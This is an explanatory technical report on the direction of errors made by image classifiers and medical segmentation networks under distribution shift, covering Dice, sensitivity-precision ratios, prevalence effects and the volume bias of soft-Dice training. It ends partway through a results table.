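# Which way image classifiers err when deployment images differ from training images

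## What a directional error is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns labels to images. Some classifiers give one label to a whole image, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Others label every pixel, a task called segmentation, and produce a mask that covers the target, the thing the user wants to find (such as a tumour, a pedestrian or a shadow). Everything else in the image is background. A classifier learns from training images that people have labelled correctly and is then used on other images. When those images differ from the training images, which researchers call distribution shift, the classifier usually makes more mistakes.

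A false positive is background that the classifier labels as target, and a false negative is target that it labels as background. The classifier has a directional error if one kind of mistake consistently outnumbers the other across images, more often than chance would produce.

For example, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Context Label Learning*, trained a 3D U-Net, a standard type of network for medical scans, to mark kidney tumours. They used 140 CT scans for training and 70 others for testing. On average the network found 83.2% of the tumour, but only 71.9% of what it marked was tumour. In the scans they picture, some of the surplus lies in healthy parts of the kidney. When they trained the same type of network on liver tumours, the surplus fell on organs outside the liver.

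The 70 test scans came from the same collection as the 140 training scans, so this network leaned towards false positives even without a change of scanner or hospital. A lean on new images alone is therefore weak evidence of the effect of a shift, which is the difference between the lean on new images and the lean on familiar ones.

The direction of an error matters because an error and its reverse are rarely equally harmful. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual examples. If a classifier labels a malignant tumour benign, the tumour may go untreated, whereas the reverse error leads to needless procedures and worry. A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian it misclassifies, whereas mistaking something else for a pedestrian makes it brake unnecessarily.

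### From a pixel to a decision

For each image, or for each pixel in segmentation, the last layer of the network puts out one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. With two classes, a target logit *a* and a background logit *b*, the probability of target is

p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

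With more classes, the denominator has one term for each class. Logits of 2 for target and 1 for background give p = 0.73, and so do logits of 12 and 11, because in the two-class case p depends only on the difference between the logits: a − b = log(p / (1 − p)).

In the last step, the program compares the target probability with a threshold. It labels the pixel as target if the probability is above the threshold and as background if it is below. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) gives 0.5 as the typical example, which is equivalent to choosing the class with the larger logit. At a threshold of 0.3, the program labels a pixel as target even when the background logit is larger by as much as 0.85. With three or more classes, programs commonly skip the threshold and choose the class with the highest probability.

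Lowering the threshold can only add pixels to the mask. Some of the new pixels will be target, which removes false negatives, and some will be background, which adds false positives. The direction of error therefore depends on both the network and its threshold, and an engineer can often change it without retraining. Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026), in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, use this to produce low, middle and high estimates of a tumour's volume. They train three output branches with different penalties and apply thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively.

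By the same arithmetic, a shift can push errors in one direction. Suppose a new scanner raises a − b by 1 for every pixel. Every pixel that had a probability between 0.27 and 0.5 now crosses the threshold, and the mask grows. If the scanner lowers a − b by 1 instead, the mask shrinks. The effect on the number of errors depends on how many of the pixels that crossed were background and how many were target.

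A classifier can be calibrated and still make directional errors. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% of the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8 contain the target. Researchers can also tabulate calibration error separately at each level of confidence. Suppose a classifier scores 100 blurry images at 0.4 each, and 40 of them contain the target. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on these images, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags none of them, and all 40 of its errors are misses.

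### Four kinds of shift

An appearance shift, technically called covariate shift, is a change in how images look that leaves the right answer for any given image the same. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or changes its imaging protocol, or when a camera is used in fog. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) also uses "covariate shift" for a change in who the patients are, such as a different ratio of men to women.

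Prevalence is the share of images or pixels that belong to the target class. In a prevalence shift, the images within each class look the same as before, but the proportions of the classes change. This shift is common in medicine because disease rates vary by region and over time. It can reverse the direction of error even when the network's error rates on sick and healthy patients stay the same. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of diseased chest X-rays and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. The table gives its errors on 1,000 X-rays.

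| Prevalence | Diseased X-rays missed | Healthy X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 |

At a prevalence of 5%, the classifier flags 140 of 1,000 X-rays, although only 50 of the 1,000 show disease. Anyone who reports "more false positives" has to say whether they mean the count or the rate among healthy cases, because the rate here stays the same when prevalence changes.

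The link between object and background can also change. If cows stand mostly on grass in the training images, a network can learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) create this kind of shift deliberately in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*. In one of their datasets, land birds appear against land and water birds against water in 95% of the training images, while the test images contain all four combinations in equal numbers. The birds and backgrounds may all be familiar to the network, and only how they are paired changes.

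Finally, deployment images may contain a kind of object that appeared in no training image, such as a surgical clip in a scan or an overturned lorry on a road. Softmax probabilities sum to one over the training classes, so they assign no probability to "none of these". A two-class segmenter must therefore label the clip as either tumour or background. The tumour label would be a false positive, and the background label would be correct, though perhaps by luck.

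Real deployments often mix these, and they can be hard to distinguish using only the classifier's output. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in the look of the images can alter the outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does. Suppose a hospital's pneumonia classifier starts to flag twice as many X-rays. The extra flags may be correct because there is an epidemic, or most of them could be wrong because the hospital has a new X-ray machine.

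### The measures

In this report, over-segmentation means marking too much of the image as target, and under-segmentation means marking too little. Other work on images uses over-segmentation to mean splitting a single object into several pieces, as when a program cuts one cell into four, and under-segmentation to mean merging neighbouring objects.

Almost every measure of direction starts from four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix. The units may be pixels or whole images.

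| | Truly target | Truly background |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as target | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Marked as background | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

Three ratios of these counts appear throughout the literature:

- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the true target that the classifier finds
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of the true background that it leaves unmarked
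- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of what it marks that is truly target

The names of these measures vary by field. Sensitivity is also called recall, hit rate or true positive rate, and precision is also called positive predictive value. The different names cause confusion. Reinke and colleagues report that the organisers of three of 138 biomedical imaging competitions unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same measure.

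Specificity is nearly useless for measuring over-segmentation. Its denominator counts every background pixel, and a target usually fills a small part of the image, so any plausible number of false positives barely changes the result. *Computer-Assisted Analysis of Biomedical Images* (2021) calls the measure ineffective for this reason when the region of interest is much smaller than the image. Specificity is more useful for whole-image classifiers, where a test set may hold a fair number of both classes.

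Volume gives a more direct reading. The true volume is TP + FN, the predicted volume is TP + FP, and the signed volume error is their difference as a fraction of the true volume:

signed volume error = (FP − FN) / (TP + FN).

A positive value means over-segmentation and a negative one under-segmentation. (In a flat image "volume" just means area.) Alijani and colleagues keep the two parts of this fraction separate, dividing the false positives and the false negatives each by the true volume:

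- surplus = FP / (TP + FN)
- deficit = FN / (TP + FN)

The surplus minus the deficit is the signed volume error. The surplus can exceed 100%, but the deficit cannot, because a network cannot miss more target than there is. Alijani and colleagues call the surplus the false positive rate and the deficit the false negative rate, which can mislead readers because most other work defines the false positive rate as FP / (FP + TN). The denominator there is the background, and the rate is tiny for the same reason that specificity is always close to one.

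The last measure is the predicted share of each class, (TP + FP) divided by the total number of pixels or images. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls this the model's "bias" and compares it with prevalence, (TP + FN) divided by the same total. He notes that prevalence is a property of the population, whereas the designer can control the predicted share, for instance through the threshold. Computing the predicted share doesn't require the true labels, which are needed only to compare it with prevalence.

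With several classes, the predicted shares add up to one, as do the true shares, so a network that predicts too much of one class must predict too little of at least one other. A network can therefore err in different directions for different classes. The brain-tumour segmenter of Alijani and colleagues marks too little of the necrotic core, the dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, and far too much of the oedema, the swelling around it. The two-way count does not capture some errors between classes, such as cat pixels that a network labels as dog, which Achara and colleagues count separately.

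### Reading direction from sensitivity and precision

Many papers report sensitivity and precision and never mention volume. The direction is still there to read. Divide one formula by the other and the true positives cancel:

sensitivity / precision = [TP / (TP + FN)] × [(TP + FP) / TP] = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN).

Sensitivity divided by precision equals the predicted volume divided by the true volume. A classifier therefore overestimates the volume when its sensitivity exceeds its precision, and underestimates it when the reverse holds. The relation is exact as long as all the figures come from the same set of counts and the classifier finds at least some of the target. Powers writes it as precision = recall × prevalence / bias.

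Meteorologists use the same ratio and call it frequency bias. *PARDIG* (2026), a work on estimating rainfall from satellite data, compares how often a system predicts rain above a given intensity with how often such rain fell. A ratio above 1 means the system predicts rain too often, and a ratio below 1 means it predicts rain too rarely. Two numerical weather models in the comparison, ERA5 and HRES, predict rain of 0.2 mm an hour or more too often, but their ratio drops towards zero for rain above 5 mm an hour. An image classifier that has to find both faint and obvious targets could conceivably show a similar reversal, which a single ratio over all targets would hide.

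For the kidney-tumour segmenter, the ratio is 83.2 / 71.9, or 1.16, so the network marked roughly 16% more than the true volume. This is approximate because the published figures appear to be averages over patients, and dividing one average by another can give a different result from averaging each patient's ratio.

### Equal Dice, opposite errors

The most common score in medical segmentation is none of the above. It is the Dice score, which *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) gives in its usual form:

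Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The overlap score runs from 0, when the predicted and true masks do not overlap, to 1, when they match perfectly. The formula adds false positives and false negatives together, so the score cannot show which kind of error lowered it.

For example, the true mask in a 512 by 512 pixel image might have 1,200 pixels. One network predicts a mask that covers all 1,200 and 600 more. Another predicts a mask that covers 800 of the 1,200 and nothing else.

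| | Wide mask | Narrow mask |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,200 | 800 |
| False positives | 600 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 400 |
| Dice | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Sensitivity / precision | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Signed volume error | +50% | −33% |
| Predicted share (true share 0.46%) | 0.69% | 0.31% |

The two networks tie on Dice, but a radiotherapist would not consider them equivalent, because the wide mask would send radiation into 600 pixels of healthy tissue and the narrow one would leave a third of the tumour untreated. In the specificity row, an error half the size of the tumour changes the value by only about two parts in a thousand.

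Dice can also be written as 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision). It stays the same when sensitivity and precision swap values, as they do between the two columns of the table.

Dice still penalises a missed pixel more than a surplus one, because a missed pixel also takes away a true positive. Around a Dice of 0.8, the difference is a factor of about 1.5. The wide mask has 600 wrong pixels and the narrow one only 400, yet they score the same. A mask that missed 600 pixels and added none would score 0.67. Reinke and colleagues note that overlap scores do not represent over- and under-segmentation equally, and they name radiotherapy as a field where this matters. A developer who picks the model or threshold with the best Dice will tend to end up with the more generous mask when the edge of a tumour is in doubt. Some of the over-segmentation in published results may come from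 this selection rather than from the images.

*Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* notes that the effect of over- and under-segmentation on Dice also depends on the size of the target. If a network always draws its outline one pixel too far out, a round target with a radius of 50 pixels gives a volume error of +4% and a Dice of 0.98, while one with a radius of 5 pixels gives +44% and 0.82. Both figures will therefore get worse if a new hospital sends patients with smaller tumours, even though the network draws its outlines just as before.

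The measured error also depends on who draws the reference masks, because human annotators differ over where a tumour ends. If annotators at the new hospital draw tighter outlines than those who labelled the training images, the network will appear to over-segment there. Its masks do differ from the local experts' outlines, but the images did not cause the difference.

### When the volume error misleads

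Signed volume error makes the direction easy to see, but false positives and false negatives cancel out. Suppose the predicted mask in the example again has 1,200 pixels but sits to one side, so that it covers only 600 of the tumour's 1,200 pixels. The 600 false positives offset the 600 false negatives, so the volume error is zero even though the mask misses half the tumour.

The liver-tumour segmenter of Li and colleagues had an average sensitivity of 58.8% and an average precision of 58.9%. The ratio of the two is 1.00, which suggests that the network marked about as much tissue as there was tumour. Yet by the same rough arithmetic, it missed about 41% of the tumour and marked a nearly equal amount of tissue that was not tumour, some of it in other organs. Li and colleagues describe the network as prone to over-segmentation, and it does produce many false positives, but it produces about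 as many false negatives. Its false positives alone could be called a directional error, but the definition used here requires an excess of one kind of error over the other. By that definition, the kidney network has a directional error and the liver network, on these averages, does not.

The remedy is to report both the surplus and the deficit. They are roughly 33% and 17% of the true volume for the kidney network, and 41% each for the liver network. A shift that raises both by the same amount makes the classifier less accurate without favoring either kind of error.

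The choice of unit can cause another kind of cancellation. A scan may contain one large lesion and several small ones. In an example from Reinke and colleagues, sensitivity is nearly perfect when measured by voxels (three-dimensional pixels) because the network covers the large lesion, but lower when measured by lesions because it misses some of the small ones. If its mask also spills over the edge of the large lesion, the network marks too much volume but detects too few lesions. An oncologist checking whether the cancer has spread needs the lesion count.

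### Per-image and pooled figures

With more than one image, we can either pool them, which means adding up the pixels of all the images and computing each measure once, or compute each measure for every image and then average. The two methods can give results with opposite signs.

Suppose a test set has ten images, each from a different patient. One contains a large target of 10,000 pixels, and the network marks 8,000 of them and no others. Each of the other nine contains a small target of 100 pixels, and the network marks 200. Across all ten images, the targets cover 10,900 pixels and the network marks 9,800, a pooled error of −10%. The average of the ten per-image errors is +88%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled error describes the typical target pixel, which lies in the large target, while the per-image average describes the typical patient.

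Papers do not always make clear which of these they report, and a software default can determine the choice without researchers noticing. Reinke and colleagues note that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, by default computed Dice over all the pixels of a data set at once, so that success on large structures could hide failure on small ones. A reader can sometimes tell from the numbers which method was used. For the liver network, Li and colleagues report a sensitivity of 58.8%, a precision of 58.9% and a Dice score of 54.4%. A single set of counts with that sensitivity and precision would give a Dice score of about 59%, which suggests that they averaged over patients.

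Averaging per-image volume errors introduces its own upward bias, because the error cannot fall below −100% but has no upper limit. A network that doubles the volume in one image (+100%) and halves it in the next (−50%) has an average error of +25%, although it was wrong by the same factor both times. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to true volume removes this bias, since the logarithms of 2 and ½ cancel. Using the median also helps if there are enough images for it to be meaningful.

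Per-image figures are also needed to tell whether a lean recurs or is due to chance. If a network had no lean, its output for each image would be as likely to be too large as too small. In a test on 20 images, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5 would then occur only about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, which they often are not. Reinke and colleagues warn against treating many images of one patient as separate cases. Twenty slices from two patients are closer to two observations than to twenty. A classifier that labels whole images gets each one either right or wrong, so the natural groups to check for a recurring lean are patients, hospitals or cameras.

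Images with no target are the hardest to score. Their true volume is zero, so sensitivity and volume error are undefined, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows that many common measures divide by zero when the true and predicted masks are both empty. Researchers often leave such images out. Li and colleagues, for example, dropped 13 of the 131 liver scans because they contained no tumour. This is understandable, but it affects the measured direction of error, because the only possible error in a scan without a tumour is a false positive. A test set without such scans therefore understates how often the network will find a tumour in a healthy patient. In a screening programme, most people are healthy, so most scans will be of this kind.

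## What theory predicts about the direction of error

Most mathematical results on distribution shift give an upper bound on the total error rate for new data, usually the error rate on familiar data plus a measure of how much the two kinds of data differ. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) works towards a bound of this kind. Such a bound cannot predict the direction of error, because the same total could consist of false positives, false negatives or any mixture. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, bounds the two kinds of error separately, but both bounds get worse as the shift grows, so they don't predict the direction either.

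The size of a shift does not determine whether accuracy falls. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies classifiers for tabular data, defines a fixed classifier's mistake region as all the cases it gets wrong. Accuracy drops only if the shift moves cases into that region, and a shift of the same size that moves cases out of it leaves accuracy the same or better.

The argument extends to the direction of error if we split the mistake region into background that the classifier labels as target and target that it labels as background. The direction depends on which part gains more cases, and predicting that requires an assumption about what has changed. Three assumptions are simple enough to work through by hand: that only the prevalence changes, that the scores shift while the threshold stays fixed, or that the network produces the mask its training objective rewards.

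### When only the prevalence changes

As the X-ray example showed, a change in prevalence alone can reverse the direction of error. To find the prevalence at which it turns, take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and suppose that both figures hold at every hospital. On N images with prevalence π, it makes

misses = N × π × 0.10

false alarms = N × (1 − π) × 0.05.

The table gives the results for 10,000 images.

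| Prevalence | Images with the target | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 95% |
| 33.3% | 3,333 | 333 | 333 | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 495 | 15% |

At 50% prevalence, misses outnumber false alarms two to one. At 1%, there are about 50 false alarms for every miss. The two errors are equally common when 0.10π = 0.05(1 − π), which gives π = 1/3. For any classifier, the crossover is at

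π* = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)].

The classifier flags too many images when the true prevalence, π, is below one third, and too few when it is above. The share of images it flags is 0.05 + 0.85π, which always lies between π and one third. When the prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the flagged share falls only from 47.5% to 5.85%.

When targets are rare, the prediction that false alarms will outnumber misses holds across a wide range of error rates. If 100 of 10,000 images contain targets, a classifier could miss all 100 and still make more false alarms than misses. At 90% sensitivity, misses would outnumber false alarms only if specificity exceeded about 99.9%.

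The derivation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the new hospital. They do in a pure prevalence shift, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues define it in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. The assumption fails if, for example, a screening programme finds smaller and earlier tumours than the clinic that supplied the training images.

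In segmentation, the assumption that sensitivity stays the same when prevalence changes almost always fails. Smaller tumours take up less of the image, but a larger share of their pixels lie near an edge, where the right label is most in doubt. In a round tumour with a radius of 50 pixels, about 8% of the area is within two pixels of the edge. With a radius of 5 pixels, it is 64%. Sensitivity is therefore likely to change along with prevalence, and the crossover formula no longer applies with the old figures.

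An engineer who knows the new prevalence can correct for it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image contains the target, p / (1 − p), are the odds before anyone looks at the image multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. A prevalence shift changes only the odds beforehand. For a calibrated network that learned at prevalence π₀ and now works at π₁, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

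*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) defines the odds multiplication of two probabilities as a ⊗ b = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]. If half of the training images contained the target, the corrected score at a deployment prevalence of π₁ is p′ = p ⊗ π₁. At a prevalence of 1%, an original score of 0.9 drops to 0.9 ⊗ 0.01 ≈ 0.08, and only images that originally scored above 0.99 stay above a threshold of 0.5.

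### When the scores move and the threshold does not

A change in the look of the images can alter the classifier's scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for background images and 2 for target images. With a threshold of 1, the classifier flags 15.9% of the background images and misses 15.9% of the targets.

If a new scanner raises every score by 0.5, the classifier flags 30.9% of the background images and misses only 6.7% of the targets. With equal numbers of target and background images, the log-odds that an image with score x is a target are 2x − 2, so raising the score by 0.5 raises the log-odds by 1. This matches the earlier example of a scanner that raises a − b by 1.

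Many studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen target image scores higher than a randomly chosen background image. The AUC depends only on how the images rank, so here it stays at 0.92 when all the scores rise together. A hospital that checks only the AUC would conclude that the new scanner had made no difference, although false positives have nearly doubled.

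| Change in scores | Background flagged | Targets missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| All rise by 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.92 |
| All fall by 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.92 |
| Only target scores fall by 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.86 |
| Only background scores rise by 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.86 |
| Both spread out (standard deviation 1.5) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 0.83 |

If only the target scores fall, for instance because tumours show up more faintly on the new scanner, misses rise and false positives don't change. If only the background scores rise, only false positives rise. The AUC drops to 0.86 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If the scores of both classes become noisier, the classifier gets considerably worse, but misses and false positives rise equally, so the shift has no direction.

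Varied backgrounds would cause over-segmentation only if they pushed the scores of background pixels up towards the threshold, or at least raised them more than they lowered the scores of target pixels. We need experiments to find out whether they do, because the answer can't be derived from the arithmetic.

The size of the effect depends on how many scores lie close to the threshold. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) proves that, for any distribution of scores, raising every score by δ increases the share above a fixed boundary by exactly the share that lay within δ below it. In the example with equal classes, 12% of the scores lie between 0.5 and 1, so the flagged share rises from 50% to 62%. If the target scores were centred on 6 and the threshold set at 3, the same rise of 0.5 would increase false positives only from 0.1% to 0.6%. In a segmented scan, the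 pixels with scores near the threshold are mostly at the edges of the target, so a uniform rise in scores should move the outline outwards and leave the inside of the mask unchanged.

The number of false alarms and misses also depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the original classifier makes about 1,571 false alarms and 16 misses in 10,000 images. If a scanner lowers every score by 0.5, false alarms fall to 661 and misses rise to 31. Misses then make up a larger share of the errors, but false alarms still outnumber them by about 20 to 1, and total errors fall from about 1,587 to 692.

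With these scores, correcting for prevalence shifts the errors strongly towards misses. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the corrected classifier needs 99 times as much evidence to flag an image, which puts the threshold at a score of 3.3. In 10,000 images it then makes about 5 false alarms but misses 90 of the 100 targets. This total of about 95 errors is the lowest any threshold can give, but a classifier that never flagged anything would make only 100. Minimising the number of errors is a poor aim when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and the threshold should then reflect that difference in harm.

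Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence may severely damage calibration and clinical performance when the appearance of the images has changed rather than the prevalence. Suppose that half the images still contain the target, but the new scanner raises every score by 0.5, so the classifier flags 62% of the images. An engineer who assumes that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged will infer that the prevalence has risen to 68% and lower the threshold from 1 to 0.63 to correct for it. The scanner had already raised the false positive rate from 15.9% to 30.9%, and the lower threshold raises it to about 45%.

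The main weakness of the derivation is that it requires knowing which way the scores move. Real shifts also rarely change every image's score in the same way. If half of the images gain 0.5 and the other half lose 0.5, both error rates come to 18.8%. Each half errs clearly in one direction, but the two directions cancel out across the hospital's images as a whole. On badly degraded images, a network may drift towards a constant prediction, and the direction of error then depends on which side of the threshold that constant lies.

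### What the training objective rewards

A classifier can also be biased in one direction before any shift occurs. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The two most common losses in medical segmentation are cross-entropy and soft Dice. Cross-entropy scores each pixel separately, as −log of the probability the network gave to the correct label. Soft Dice is one minus the Dice score, computed from the network's probabilities instead of the zeros and ones of a finished mask.

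The two losses reward the same mask if every label is certain. They differ when labels are uncertain, for example because experts would draw different outlines. Let *m* be the probability that a pixel belongs to the target, which we could estimate as 0.4 if two of five experts include it. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output for each pixel equals *m*. Thresholding that output at one half then gives the mask with the fewest wrong pixels on average.

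The best mask for Dice is different. Suppose a mask has S pixels, of which we expect T to be target, and the expected volume of the target is V. Its Dice score is D = 2T / (S + V). Adding one more pixel, with probability *m*, changes the score to

2(T + m) / (S + V + 1),

and this is higher than D exactly when *m* is greater than D/2. It pays to keep adding pixels until none is left above that value, so the best mask contains the pixels whose probability exceeds half of the best attainable Dice score. Since Dice cannot exceed 1, the threshold is at most one half. It is 0.4 if the best attainable score is 0.8, and 0.25 if the best attainable score is 0.5. The less certain the target, the lower the threshold.

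Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues prove this result in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels* (2022). They also show that the best mask for Dice is never smaller than the best mask for accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly. Their version of Dice treats the probabilities *m* as the label. It equals the expected Dice score if every plausible label has the same volume, meaning that the experts may disagree about where the tumour is but not about how large it is. It comes close if the volumes vary little.

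A mask can be larger than the accuracy mask without being too large. Suppose that 400 pixels are certainly tumour, that another 600 around them are uncertain, and that every expert includes the same number of the uncertain pixels but not the same ones.

| Probability of each uncertain pixel | Expected volume | Best mask for accuracy | Best mask for Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 640 | 400 (−38%) | 1,000 (+56%) |
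| 0.3 | 580 | 400 (−31%) | 400 (−31%) |

If the uncertain pixels each have a 0.4 probability of being foreground, the accuracy mask under-segments and the Dice mask over-segments. At 0.3, the pixels fall below both thresholds and the two masks are equally too small. The claim that Dice causes over-segmentation therefore holds relative to accuracy, but not always relative to the real volume. Nordström and colleagues show that if the expected volume is a share v of the image, the best mask for Dice can cover anything from a share v² to the whole image, though the extremes require contrived cases.

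They also computed both masks from the outlines of real experts, without training any network. Five experts had outlined the pelvic organs of 19 patients. For the bladder, both masks were within 1% of the expected volume on average. For the neurovascular bundles, thin strands of nerves and vessels on which the experts disagreed more, the accuracy mask averaged 78% of the expected volume and the Dice mask 127%. For lung nodules outlined by four experts, the averages were 100% and 143%.

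The lung data also contain cases where the theory should not apply. The largest Dice mask had four times the expected volume, and the smallest accuracy mask was empty. The formula gives both results for a nodule that only one of the four experts marked. Every pixel in the nodule then has a probability of 0.25, the best attainable Dice is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.2, so the Dice mask includes the whole nodule. But the experts' volumes are far from equal, since three are zero. Whether marking the nodule maximises the expected Dice depends on how the software scores an empty mask against an empty label.

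### What happens when networks are trained on Dice

Developers cannot train a network on the Dice score directly, because a finished mask changes in jumps, so they use soft Dice instead. Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023) prove in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* that this leads to the same masks as optimising Dice itself. The outputs that minimise the soft-Dice loss are 1 for pixels whose probability of belonging to the object is above half the best attainable Dice, and 0 for pixels below it. Because nearly all the outputs are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 has little effect on the mask, which makes the direction of error hard to change after training. A network trained with cross-entropy keeps its intermediate probabilities, so engineers can still change the direction of error by moving the threshold.

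Bertels, Robben and colleagues (2019) had raised the problem earlier in *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias*. Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022) give a fuller account in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice optimized segmentation maps*. They simulated a target with a certain core and an uncertain ring around it. When the ring was either all target or all background, soft Dice favoured leaving it out if its probability of being target was below one half and including it if above. This gives under-segmentation in the lower range and over-segmentation in the upper range, with no overall bias in either direction. When they divided the ring into 4 or 16 independent parts, the switch came at a lower probability, so over-segmentation covered a wider range.

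The two groups' results are consistent. If the ring is all or nothing, the true volume varies a great deal, and the condition that Nordström and colleagues set does not hold. If the ring has many independent parts, their variations average out and the volume is nearly constant. For a ring with four times the volume of the core, the rule of half the best Dice then includes the ring in the mask once its probability exceeds 0.31. Soft Dice should therefore tend to produce generous masks when many small stretches of the border are in doubt independently of one another, but it has no such tendency when the doubt is whether an entire lesion belongs to the target.

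Bertels and colleagues then trained four models of increasing complexity, from logistic regression to a large U-Net, on four medical tasks. The table gives the average volume error in millilitres for the simplest and largest models on three of the tasks, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Task | Model | Cross-entropy | Soft Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI | Logistic regression | −96 | +257 |
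| | Large U-Net | −9 | −4 |
| Final stroke damage, predicted from MRI before treatment | Logistic regression | −19 | +79 |
| | Large U-Net | −13 | +3 |
| Core of a stroke, from CT | Logistic regression | −25 | +33 |
| | Large U-Net | −6 | +6 |

Soft Dice gave the larger masks in all six rows, as the theory requires. In the large U-Net, however, the over-segmentation nearly disappeared and was statistically significant only for the core of the stroke. For brain tumours, it turned into a slight under-segmentation, perhaps because every model badly underestimated one patient's tumour. Soft Dice's built-in tendency to over-segment seems to be serious mainly where the images or the model leave a lot of doubt.

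Bertels and colleagues' conclusion that cross-entropy gives almost unbiased volumes applies to the sum of the network's probabilities, not to the mask. For the stroke damage, the volumes summed from the large network's probabilities were 0.2 ml too large on average, while its masks were 13 ml too small. Each pixel with a probability of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the sum and nothing to the mask. A hospital that uses the masks therefore gets under-segmentation from cross-entropy, and switching to soft Dice reduces or reverses it.

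Nordström, Hult and Maki (2023), in *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation*, tested whether the threshold explains the difference between the losses. They distorted the outlines of three organs in CT scans to imitate annotators with shaky hands, and trained a 3D U-Net on 400 scans per organ. For the oesophagus, a thin tube, under the strongest distortion, the network trained with cross-entropy had a Dice score of 0.14 and the one trained with soft Dice had 0.31. Replacing the cross-entropy network's threshold of one half with the theoretical threshold raised its score to 0.35. Without distortion, all three scores were about 0.86. The threshold therefore accounts for the gap, which appears only when the labels are uncertain.

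The theoretical threshold varies between images because the best attainable Dice varies. *RankSEG* (2022) therefore ranks the pixels by probability and estimates how many to include, instead of using a fixed threshold.

Even with a low threshold, thin structures disappear from the mask when the distortion is large enough, because the probability of a thin branch spreads over so wide an area that none of its pixels reaches the threshold. Nordström and colleagues show that thin parts and holes vanish both from the masks that maximize accuracy and from those that maximize Dice. The same mask can therefore extend past the border of an organ and miss its finest branches.

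These results concern images like those used in training. They suggest that the direction of error on unfamiliar images will depend on the training loss, because doubt that comes from a blurred scan should act much like doubt that comes from disagreeing experts. The tumour in the earlier example had 400 certain pixels and 600 uncertain ones. If a familiar scanner shows clearly which 240 of the 600 are tumour, networks trained with either loss would mark the correct 640 pixels. If a new scanner blurs the border, so that a network can tell only that each of the 600 pixels has a 40% chance of being tumour, the mask would shrink to 400 pixels for a network trained with cross-entropy and grow to 1,000 for one trained with soft Dice.

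This holds only if the networks are appropriately uncertain about blurred images, as if they had trained on them. Neither Bertels et al. nor Nordström et al. tested that, since they evaluated their networks on scans from the same collections used for training. On an unfamiliar scan, a network may instead be confidently wrong, and then its loss function no longer determines which way it errs. The prediction is also less clear for the many networks, including the widely used nnU-Net, that train on a sum of the two losses.

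## Training experiments: varied backgrounds and over-segmentation

The claim that varied backgrounds cause over-segmentation comes mainly from Li and colleagues, whose kidney and liver networks were described earlier. They argue that when the background contains many different tissues, a network scores some of them as target, and that this happens systematically across tasks. They support this with results from six segmentation tasks, plots of the networks' logits, and a training method that removes some of the false positives.

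They trained the same type of 3D U-Net for all six tasks, on public collections of scans that they split into training and test sets. In five tasks the network separates the target from everything else. In the sixth it separates the pancreas, the tumours in it and the background. The table gives the results on the test scans, averaged over two training runs. The last column is sensitivity divided by precision, which approximates the ratio of predicted to true volume.

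| Target | Training / test scans | Dice (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Precision (%) | Predicted / true volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumour, CT | 83 / 35 | 54.4 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 1.00 |
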